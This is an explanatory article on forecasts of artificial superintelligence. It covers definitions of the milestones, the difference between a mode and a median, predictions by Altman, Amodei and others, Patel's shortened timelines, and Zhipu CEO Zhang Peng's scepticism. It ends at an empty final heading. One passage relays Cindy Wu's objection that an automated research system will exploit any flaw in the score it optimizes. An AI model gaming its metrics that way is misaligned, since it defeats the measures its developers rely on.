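# Forecasts of When Superintelligent AI Will Arrive

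## What superintelligence means and what a forecast of it states

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and company leaders and forecasters give widely different dates for its arrival. In September 2025, Reuters reported three views. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had predicted that ASI could arrive by the end of the decade. Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had speculated that it could exist by 2035. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thought the concept was too vague to put a date on.

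Altman and Son may not disagree. They may have had different machines in mind, and "could arrive by" is consistent with almost any probability. To compare such statements, a reader has to know which machine each speaker means, how likely the speaker thinks it is to arrive by a given date, and what the speaker assumes about the world until then.

### AGI, ASI and the two classic definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than ASI. Definitions differ on whether the AI must match an average adult or a trained professional, and on how many tasks count as "most". A system that could do accounts, draft contracts and write software about as well as a competent employee might count as AGI but still be far from ASI, because it would not beat the best accountants or lawyers at anything. The term is so loose that some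 forecasters have almost stopped using it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, keeps "AGI" only as a vague label for a set of more precise milestones.

The idea of a machine well past human level is much older than the current AI industry. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ..." (Good, 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*; reproduced in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

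The definition most people now cite comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted in the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a superintelligence is any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This is slightly less strict than Good's definition, because "virtually all" allows for a machine with one weak spot, such as comic verse, which Good's "all" would exclude if taken literally.

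Both definitions require breadth, so a chess program does not qualify however well it plays. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) said in a lecture at Gresham College in London that Bostrom has to mention many domains because machines have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Speed is not enough either, though Bostrom lists it as one attribute of a superintelligence, along with quality and "collectivity" (many minds working as one). Fast calculators have existed for decades, and no one thinks of them as superintelligent. A system that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would be superhuman in mathematics, but it would not qualify on that basis alone, because it might be unable to run a clinical trial or negotiate a merger.

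American government documents now use a nearly identical phrase, "Super Intelligence", to mean AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", in everything from websites to policy papers. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory meaning of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. That would seem to include spam filters, so an agency that mentions "SI" is not claiming that ASI exists. The order also started a 60-day process to draft a new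 legal definition, but only Congress can change the statute.

### The milestones in order

Because "superintelligence" is such a broad term, the AI Futures Project divides progress toward it into steps. Much of the current debate uses the project's terms, four of which matter most.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the **Automated Coder (AC)** milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's December 2025 model uses a stricter test. An AI is an AC if it could replace every human coder at a present-day AI company and, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power, keep the work going as fast as human coders would without any AI.

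**Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Besides writing code, AI research requires choosing a direction, deciding which experiments should get scarce computing power, and interpreting the results, a skill the project calls "research taste". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that a company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. To count as a SAR in the model, an AI must pass the test for an AC and have research taste equal to that of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher.

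A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the top human experts in almost every kind of mental work, not just AI research. To qualify, it must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, as there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

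**Artificial superintelligence (ASI).** The last step puts a number on "much better". The gap between an ASI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, again across virtually all cognitive tasks. The project measures these gaps in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. If *s* is the distance above the median, the condition is

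*s*(ASI) − *s*(best human) = 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median)].

Because the median is set at zero, an ASI must be three times as far above it as the best human. Suppose the best person in some profession is 4 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. The ASI would then have to be 12 standard deviations above, which fewer than one person in 10^32 would reach on a normal curve. The "median professional" is hypothetical. The project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained for the job, so that small and large professions face the same bar. The formula is hard to apply because no exam measures ability 12 standard deviations above the median.

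The order of these milestones follows largely from their definitions. A SAR has to be an AC, and an ASI easily clears the bar for a TED-AI. AI research is a desk job, so a TED-AI could presumably do that too. Forecasters differ enormously on how long each step takes, which the definitions do not settle. The AI Futures Project describes its own translation from skill at AI research into general ability as very rough.

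Some writers use "superintelligence" for systems weaker than ASI as defined above. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, but there he means a SAR or a TED-AI. A headline about superintelligence in 2027 may therefore refer to a system that has taken over AI research and little else.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

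Forecasters care so much about AI research because of an argument Good made right after his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. This process, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human work, is called recursive self-improvement. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which today means a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress faster and faster.

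I. J. Good thought the intelligence explosion would follow "unquestionably". In the AI Futures Project's model, it depends on how quickly AI researchers get better at choosing experiments compared with how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If the researchers improve fast enough, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, progress can slow until the company gets more computing power. Some of the project's simulations go from SAR to ASI in months, while in others the explosion fizzles out.

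Mowshowitz notes that recursive self-improvement is not a single moment, but he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved.

### The parts of a forecast

Good also made a fairly well-formed forecast, with a milestone, a deadline and a probability (above 50%). He judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, part of an online record of predictions about superintelligence. The century ended without such a machine, so everyone can see that the forecast missed. One miss does not show that a forecaster was unreasonable, since a person who says 55% expects to be wrong nearly half the time.

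Good left out the conditions. In a post published on 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues included one, forecasting that a SAR will likely arrive at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments agreed on a pause next spring and no SAR appeared, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition would not have been met. Some forecasts depend much more heavily on their conditions. The same post cites a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone, without more chips, is enough to keep the feedback loop accelerating. If a reader gives that condition a 30% chance of holding, the model provides no forecast for the other 70%.

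A forecast also gives a date, which a careful forecaster expresses as a spread of probabilities over many years. Two ways of summarizing that spread as a single year are often confused. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The invented forecast below, for an unnamed milestone, shows how far apart they can be.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
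|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 9% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% (5% a year) | 77% |
| 2036–2040 | 8% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2027, which is the mode. The median is 2030, because the running total of the probabilities first passes 50% during that year. The forecaster can therefore say, without contradiction, that 2027 is the most likely year and that superintelligence probably won't arrive before 2030. The forecaster also gives a 78% chance that it won't arrive in 2027. A mean date can't be calculated, because the forecast includes some chance that superintelligence never arrives.

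Forecasts of this kind tend to be lopsided, because arrival cannot come earlier than now but can come very late. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between the last two dates is more than fifty years, compared with five years between the first two.

When work on the *AI 2027* scenario began, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 for the intelligence explosion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by another member of the team, his median had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. The team left the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year, the single year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s, and the post suggests reading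 the scenario as something like an 80th-percentile fast case. Eli Lifland gave a similar account in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), saying that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

Much of the press took 2027 as the date the team expected. When the group published its longer estimates at the end of 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with the new medians. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its estimates had lengthened, but part of the apparent delay came from comparing a mode with a median.

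### Capability and economic effect

All four milestones describe what an AI could do. A company might have an AC and still keep its engineers, out of caution or because of their contracts. A system passes the TED-AI test if it could automate 95% of remote jobs, given money and three months to prepare, so it could pass before any office had changed. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI has some capability, the time until it has an impact in the physical world, and the time until humans can no longer change the course of events. A forecast of ASI in 2030 is therefore compatible with a forecast that job statistics will still look ordinary in 2032.

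Some forecasts start from AI's effect on the world. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median estimate of 2050 for "transformative AI", which she defined as AI with an impact at least as big as the Industrial Revolution's. Another method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, on the order of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but doubts that the trend will hold, and it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

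Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median year for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task was 2047, but the median year for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the 69-year gap, at least on a literal reading, because "automatable" describes what machines could do. More likely, many respondents had not thought the question through, since answers also varied widely depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

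## Predictions of superintelligence by about 2030

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both think AI could match or outdo the best human minds before 2030. Neither uses the AI Futures Project's milestones, and most of the systems they describe fall short of ASI.

### What company leaders have predicted

Sam Altman's predicted dates have moved closer. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported this remark, but its headline is much stronger than what he said, since a machine can do things people can't without surpassing human intelligence, as calculators do. Altman also thought that in "another couple of years" AI might well make scientific discoveries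 that people cannot make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. A system could do that in one science and still be very bad at running a company.

The following month OpenAI set dates for two steps toward superintelligence: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information treated these as a very specific prediction by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Altman called them a goal and said OpenAI might "totally fail" at it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). Such targets are some evidence of what the staff think is feasible, but companies also set targets they half expect to miss.

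Altman went further in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he said OpenAI "may be only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. He also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. This second claim is about total capacity, so billions of copies of a fairly ordinary mind could make it true without any of them being superintelligent. People may also disagree on how to add up intellectual capacity.

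Altman set a higher bar for superintelligence itself. According to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026), he expected it at some point to do a better job than the chief executives of many companies and better research than the best scientists, which is roughly TED-AI. CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026) also quotes his caveat: "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration."

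By July 2026, Sam Altman was saying on a podcast that we are more or less in the singularity already, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). The term usually refers to the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves faster than people can predict or control. Altman can hardly have meant that literally, since six weeks later OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) still gave March 2028 as the target for the company's automated researcher and stated that people still set its research priorities.

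In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a data center". Each genius would be at least the intellectual equal of a Nobel Prize winner, use a computer the way an office worker does, and be able to act on the physical world through it. *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei put the population at 50 million. One such genius would be close to a TED-AI, and 50 million working together might amount to more than that, depending on how well they cooperated.

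Amodei is unusual among company leaders in giving probabilities. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that he was 90% confident of getting there within ten years and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. Together, these figures put half the probability before early 2029 and another 40% in the seven years after that. He split the remaining 10% between shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the chance that AI never quite masters work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Later in the conversation he raised the ten-year figure to 95% or 99%, which suggests that 90% was a rough estimate.

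Masayoshi Son's speculative date of 2035 is later than either. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity and that the change would be 100 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but he gave no date. Three months earlier in New Delhi, he and AI researcher Yann LeCun had questioned whether current architectures could reach even AGI. In June 2026, Elon Musk said that AI and robots would produce so many goods that money would stop being relevant "at some point in the future".

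| Speaker | Date of statement | Term used | Date predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | September 2025 | Models that do things we cannot | By 2030 |
| Altman, Pachocki | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of true superintelligence | Perhaps about 2028 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Country of geniuses in a data center | About 50% by early 2029, 90% by early 2036 |
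| Son | By September 2025 | ASI | Could exist by 2035 |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | Foothills of the singularity | None |
| Musk | June 2026 | Money stops being relevant | None |

### The reasoning behind the short dates

Amodei's argument goes back to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He held that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, chiefly the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working at larger scale. Developers first saw steady returns to these ingredients in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. Amodei says the same now holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. On mathematics contests and a wide range of other tasks, performance is log-linear in training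 time. If *T* is the training time,

score = *a* + *b* log *T*,

so each doubling of *T* adds the same amount to the score. Ten such gains take about a thousand times as much training (2^10 = 1,024). Progress therefore stays steady only while companies keep multiplying what they spend.

The argument also depends on models applying their skills to tasks they weren't trained on. Amodei cites OpenAI's early language models as a precedent. GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, didn't generalize well, but GPT-2 did after training on a wide range of internet text. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as its training tasks expand from contest problems to code and other work.

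Inspired by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Patel raised the objection that a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom exercises to learn Excel. Amodei conceded that it is a puzzle why models need to train on trillions of words, far more than any person reads, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. He said a trained model already learns well from the material it is given, up to about a million words, and he saw a good chance that developers would add longer-lasting learning on the job within a year or two.

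More computing power alone might produce fairly smooth progress, but company leaders forecast early dates because they expect AI to do more and more of the research. In February Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. A constant 20% speedup would only shorten ten years of progress to a little over eight, so his forecast depends on the speedup continuing to grow, as he expects it to. His co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that within a year or two a model might train its own successor from start to finish, at least as a proof of concept with a model well behind the best. He did not expect this to happen in 2026.

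The speed of recent progress is another argument for these forecasts. In New Delhi, Altman supported his forecast by saying that an OpenAI model had solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems with no published proofs. By late November that example was out of date, because Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*.

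The pace also surprised people outside the companies. In the spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described AI completing software projects that would take people months or years, if the results were easy to check. One generation of coding models had far exceeded the author's expectations, and the next exceeded them again even after the author had raised them.

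### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel had spent more than a year arguing that AI was missing something basic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called himself moderately bearish in the short term. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to create exercises that taught AI to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. He questioned why anyone would need to do that if the models were close to learning as people do.

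Patel's favorite example came from his own staff. In February 2026 he told Amodei that a model could pick clips from a transcript at about a seven out of ten, but that he couldn't coach it toward ten as he would a new video editor. Later that year, in *Grant Sanderson*, a conversation with the maker of a popular series of mathematics videos, he was still asking how long AI's abilities could stay this narrow. He wondered whether AI might solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, while still being unable to do many of the jobs people do.

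By October, Patel had shortened his forecast. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that AI was a couple of years from matching humans in all cognitive domains, and that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). That person would not tell him why, so the nine-month forecast is very weak evidence. A month later, Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) set out his own reasons. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Now he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though it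 corresponds to a TED-AI.

The argument rests mostly on progress in mathematics. Patel says that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that this progress is mostly in proofs, with very little sign that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but treats it as support for the argument, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

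He then argues that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept such as group theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by trying it. Testing thousands of ideas and combining results from neighboring fields would therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but many had already seen the value of its main component, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher Patel knows, thinks someone could have put it together two years earlier.

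Patel also cites signs that the process has started. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

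The argument doesn't require AI to be good at most jobs today, and Patel doesn't think it is. A reader who used AI at work told him that he was seeing nothing of the kind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not be his video editor. He still holds much of his old complaint, but he no longer thinks AI needs human-like learning to do AI research, and he expects automated researchers to supply whatever is missing. He imagines them making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so he is counting on a much larger acceleration than the doubling METR found.

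Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that deciding what to measure is most of the difficulty, because a research system can only improve a score that someone has defined, and it will exploit any flaw in the definition. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also cited a study he commissioned, in which better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

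That answers part of the objection, since it shows that AI could improve pretraining by optimizing a measurable score. But a model that predicts text better will not necessarily learn from six months of feedback as well as a human video editor does. Patel expects general methods to carry over, as the transformer did when it spread from translation to nearly every other area of AI. The transformer is a good precedent, although researchers did not have to discover it within a year.

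Many forecasters, including Patel, shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz thinks this shift was in the right direction but late. In his view, the companies had been saying much the same for months, and people should have listened.

### Money and motives

People didn't listen partly because AI companies benefit from predicting early dates. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon have superintelligent AI, and talented researchers prefer to work where they expect a breakthrough. Altman spoke in New Delhi during a funding round, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026) noted. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when he announced the singularity, and Anthropic has similar plans. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by Dean Ball of OpenAI, Anthropic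 disclosed in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Such filings are written for investors, but American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in them.

The leaders also warn about the dangers of their technology, which most companies don't do when advertising a product. Amodei has long called for stronger safety regulation. Altman wants an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to complete recursive self-improvement safely. A cynic could say that warning about a dangerously powerful product is also a way to claim that it is powerful, and Altman himself has complained that other companies describe frightening futures.

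Better evidence against the hype theory comes from people with less to gain. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that nobody can dismiss these views as charlatanism, because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. Patel doesn't run an AI company either, though AI firms, including Google, have sponsored his podcast.

A company's spending is another check on whether its leader believes his forecast. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic doesn't buy every chip it can if a country of geniuses is a year or two away. Amodei replied that he is sure of the technology but not of how soon the revenue will follow, which he thought could take one to five years. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more such years would bring it to $1 trillion, but if Anthropic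 ordered that much computing power for 2027 and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thought that the company's actions didn't fully reflect Amodei's optimism, but that some caution was necessary at that rate of growth. That seems fair. Anthropic's caution is consistent with Amodei believing his own dates, though he isn't staking the company on them.

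### The record so far

In 2025, Amodei made his best-known dated claim, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He defended it in February 2026, saying that this had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers, and that critics had misheard him as predicting 90% fewer software engineers. He now distinguishes several milestones: AI writing 90% of the lines of code, AI writing all of them, AI doing all of today's engineering tasks, and a 90% drop in demand for engineers. The distinction is sound, and some of his critics did confuse the first milestone with the last. But people took the original claim to be about code in general, and "at some places" is a much narrower claim. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to short timelines, judged the prediction "still clearly wrong".

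Amodei made a more accurate forecast in 2023, when he told Patel that within three years an hour's conversation with an AI would be hard to distinguish from one with a well-educated person. Patel agrees that Amodei was right, but he felt oddly let down because he had assumed that any system so fluent would also automate much of white-collar work.

OpenAI says that it met its September 2026 deadline for an automated research intern. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded itself. OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its data, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute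 the claim, but OpenAI still has a long way to go to build a researcher that could work largely alone by March 2028. In mathematics, AI has arguably met Altman's looser test of September 2025 ahead of time, by making discoveries that people cannot make on their own.

Anthropic officially predicted AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. He also said that everyone in Washington will know when the "country of geniuses" exists, and that it will be able to edit the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's videos, for which Patel was still using human editors as of late November 2026.

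## The view of Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng

Zhang Peng gave his opinion of superintelligence on 30 September 2025, the day Zhipu released the language model GLM-4.6. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now one of China's leading AI developers. Zhang neither endorsed nor quite contradicted the end-of-the-decade prediction Altman had made a week earlier.

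### What he said

According to Reuters, Zhang thought the concept of ASI was too vague for a specific timeline. "People reach different conclusions when discussing this issue," he said. In his view, reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 "might mean surpassing humans in one or several aspects", with AI "likely still falling far short in many areas".

Zhang argued that superintelligence is too vague a concept for anyone to predict when it will arrive. He said AI may pass humans in one or several respects by 2030 but will probably still be far behind them in many others.

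Few people would dispute that AI may pass humans in some respects, and Altman had said much the same that month. Zhang differs from the American forecasters mainly in expecting AI to lag behind humans in other areas. If he is right, there will be no ASI in 2030, and Patel will have been wrong to expect AI to match the best human experts in every field by then.

Zhang's claim about 2030 is compatible with his view that superintelligence is too vague a concept to put a date on, because people can often tell that something falls outside a vague category. Nobody has settled how many grains of sand make a heap, for example, but three grains clearly don't. Similarly, Zhang can refuse to say where superintelligence begins and still think that a machine with many large weaknesses doesn't have it.

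Zhang did not say that superintelligence is far off. A machine that falls short in many areas in 2030 could catch up by 2032, and Son's date of 2035 is also consistent with Zhang's remark. The word "likely" leaves some chance of a much stronger machine in 2030, though he didn't say how large a chance.

### How other outlets reported it

Reuters opened its article with a bolder claim than any it quoted, that ASI "may be available by 2030" but would probably surpass humans only in some aspects. A system with that limit would not be ASI. A Pakistani newspaper ran the same text as Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), whose title contains the same contradiction.

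Other reports turned the remark into a denial. The Indonesian news site VOI reported in the headline of *Zhipu AI China* that Zhipu had declared full superintelligence can't be achieved by 2030. The English text looks machine-translated, as it renders "ASI" as "breast milk", which the letters stand for in Indonesian. It also drops Zhang's "likely", so that AI "will remain far behind" in many areas. AI Apps' *China Zhipu AI believes complete artificial superintelligence will not happen before 2030* added reasons involving AI's architecture and its need for computing power that do not appear in the Reuters report.

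AI CERTS's *Artificial Superintelligence Forecast* reported that Zhang predicted superintelligence for 2030, which is nearly the opposite of what Reuters quoted him as saying. According to the forecast, he expects better architectures, more computing power and self-improving systems to converge within five years, so that AI begins to outperform humans at most intellectual tasks.

### The case for Zhang's view

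The only argument Reuters reported from Zhang was that the term is vague. He explained his thinking about AI at much greater length to Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investment platform Xueqiu. Their conversation, which seems to date from 2026, appeared in English as Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. They discussed AGI and the history of the field but not a date for ASI, so any argument for his 2025 remark drawn from the interview is a reconstruction.

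Fang asked whether algorithms, data or computing power was holding AI back most. Zhang replied that the answer keeps changing. People first thought better algorithms would lead straight to AGI. As models grew, the worry was that the internet didn't have enough text to train them. After researchers eased that problem, the worry shifted to computing power, until Nvidia and others produced more chips. Now, he said, attention is back on algorithms, because current ones learn inefficiently and tend to lose old skills when they acquire new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The transformer may eventually need replacing.

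He told a similar story about earlier decades. By the early 1970s, researchers were promising general AI within 20 years, but their computers were weak and their methods worked only on problems that could be written out in symbols. A critical British report in 1973 helped end the funding. In the next boom, engineers tried to write down experts' knowledge as rules, but nobody could list all the rules of medicine, for instance, and the computation needed grew explosively as they tried.

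One can build an argument against precise dates out of this history. As a simplification that Zhang doesn't offer himself, suppose that the scarcest input sets the pace:

progress = min(algorithms, data, computing power).

A forecaster who extrapolates from growth in computing power will be right as long as computing power is the scarcest of the three. After that, more chips add little until someone fixes the new shortage, and past data can't show how long that will take. This is a serious objection to Amodei's case for short timelines, which relies on steady returns to scale.

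Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, has described what such a limit might look like to a developer. In remarks at a Beijing conference in January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he said that a developer might increase its training data from 10 terabytes to 30 and then to 100, but would have to ask what the last step gained and what it cost. Without new ideas, he said, a company could spend one or two billion and get very little for it. He wanted the field to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment.

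In the recent part of the history Zhang recounts, every bottleneck lasted only a few years, which weakens this argument. He calls the process "an upward spiral" and doesn't predict that it will stall. His account is therefore a good reason to spread a forecast over more years, but a weak reason to move the whole forecast later. Tang was also confident that a new approach to training would emerge during 2026. If algorithms are now the main constraint, automated AI researchers would be working directly on that constraint.

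Zhang has a better argument in the breadth of ASI, which can't arrive until AI has mastered the slowest of the required domains. Suppose there are ten important domains and AI has a 90% chance of mastering each by 2030. If the chances were independent, the probability of mastering all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. This calculation isn't Zhang's either, and it exaggerates the effect of breadth, because the chances aren't independent when one general model can improve in many domains at once.

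Zhang has defended Zhipu's decision to build general models against some Chinese companies that argued for small, specialized models trained on professional data. He replied that a developer can add the same data to a general model, which then often outperforms the specialized one. But this works only if someone has the data, so AI may continue to fall short in fields where experts have never written down most of what they know. Zhang's expectation seems quite reasonable for those fields.

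Zhang has consistently described AGI as a vague concept. He told Fang that it has no authoritative definition, but that people can probably achieve it if they don't define it "in some absurd way". He mentioned one common standard, the average human level across a wide range of abilities. A developer who adopts a standard like that can work backward to the techniques needed to meet it. Tang made a similar point in a January letter to Zhipu's staff, published in 陈 (2026), *智谱上市首日，唐杰发内部信*. He said that nobody, Zhipu included, could yet define AGI accurately or say how to build it.

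Even within Zhipu, standards for superintelligence vary a lot. Zhang described a five-level scale that the company once drew up: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He put current models around the middle of the self-learning level. Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence don't mention consciousness, so if Zhang had the top level in mind when he said that AI would fall short, he and Altman were discussing different things. Tang told the January conference that combining three strengths of computers (storage and calculation, programming, and search) might produce "so-called 'superintelligence'". He said it would perhaps exceed humans "in certain areas", a standard that existing AI may already meet.

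Zhang has a point about the word, but forecasters can still predict when something more precisely defined will arrive, as the AI Futures Project does. He also told Fang, as a more general reason for not looking far ahead, that people can only extrapolate from the past and never foresee what lies outside their experience. If he is right, that also weakens his own expectation that AI will still have many weaknesses in 2030.

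### What Zhipu has said since

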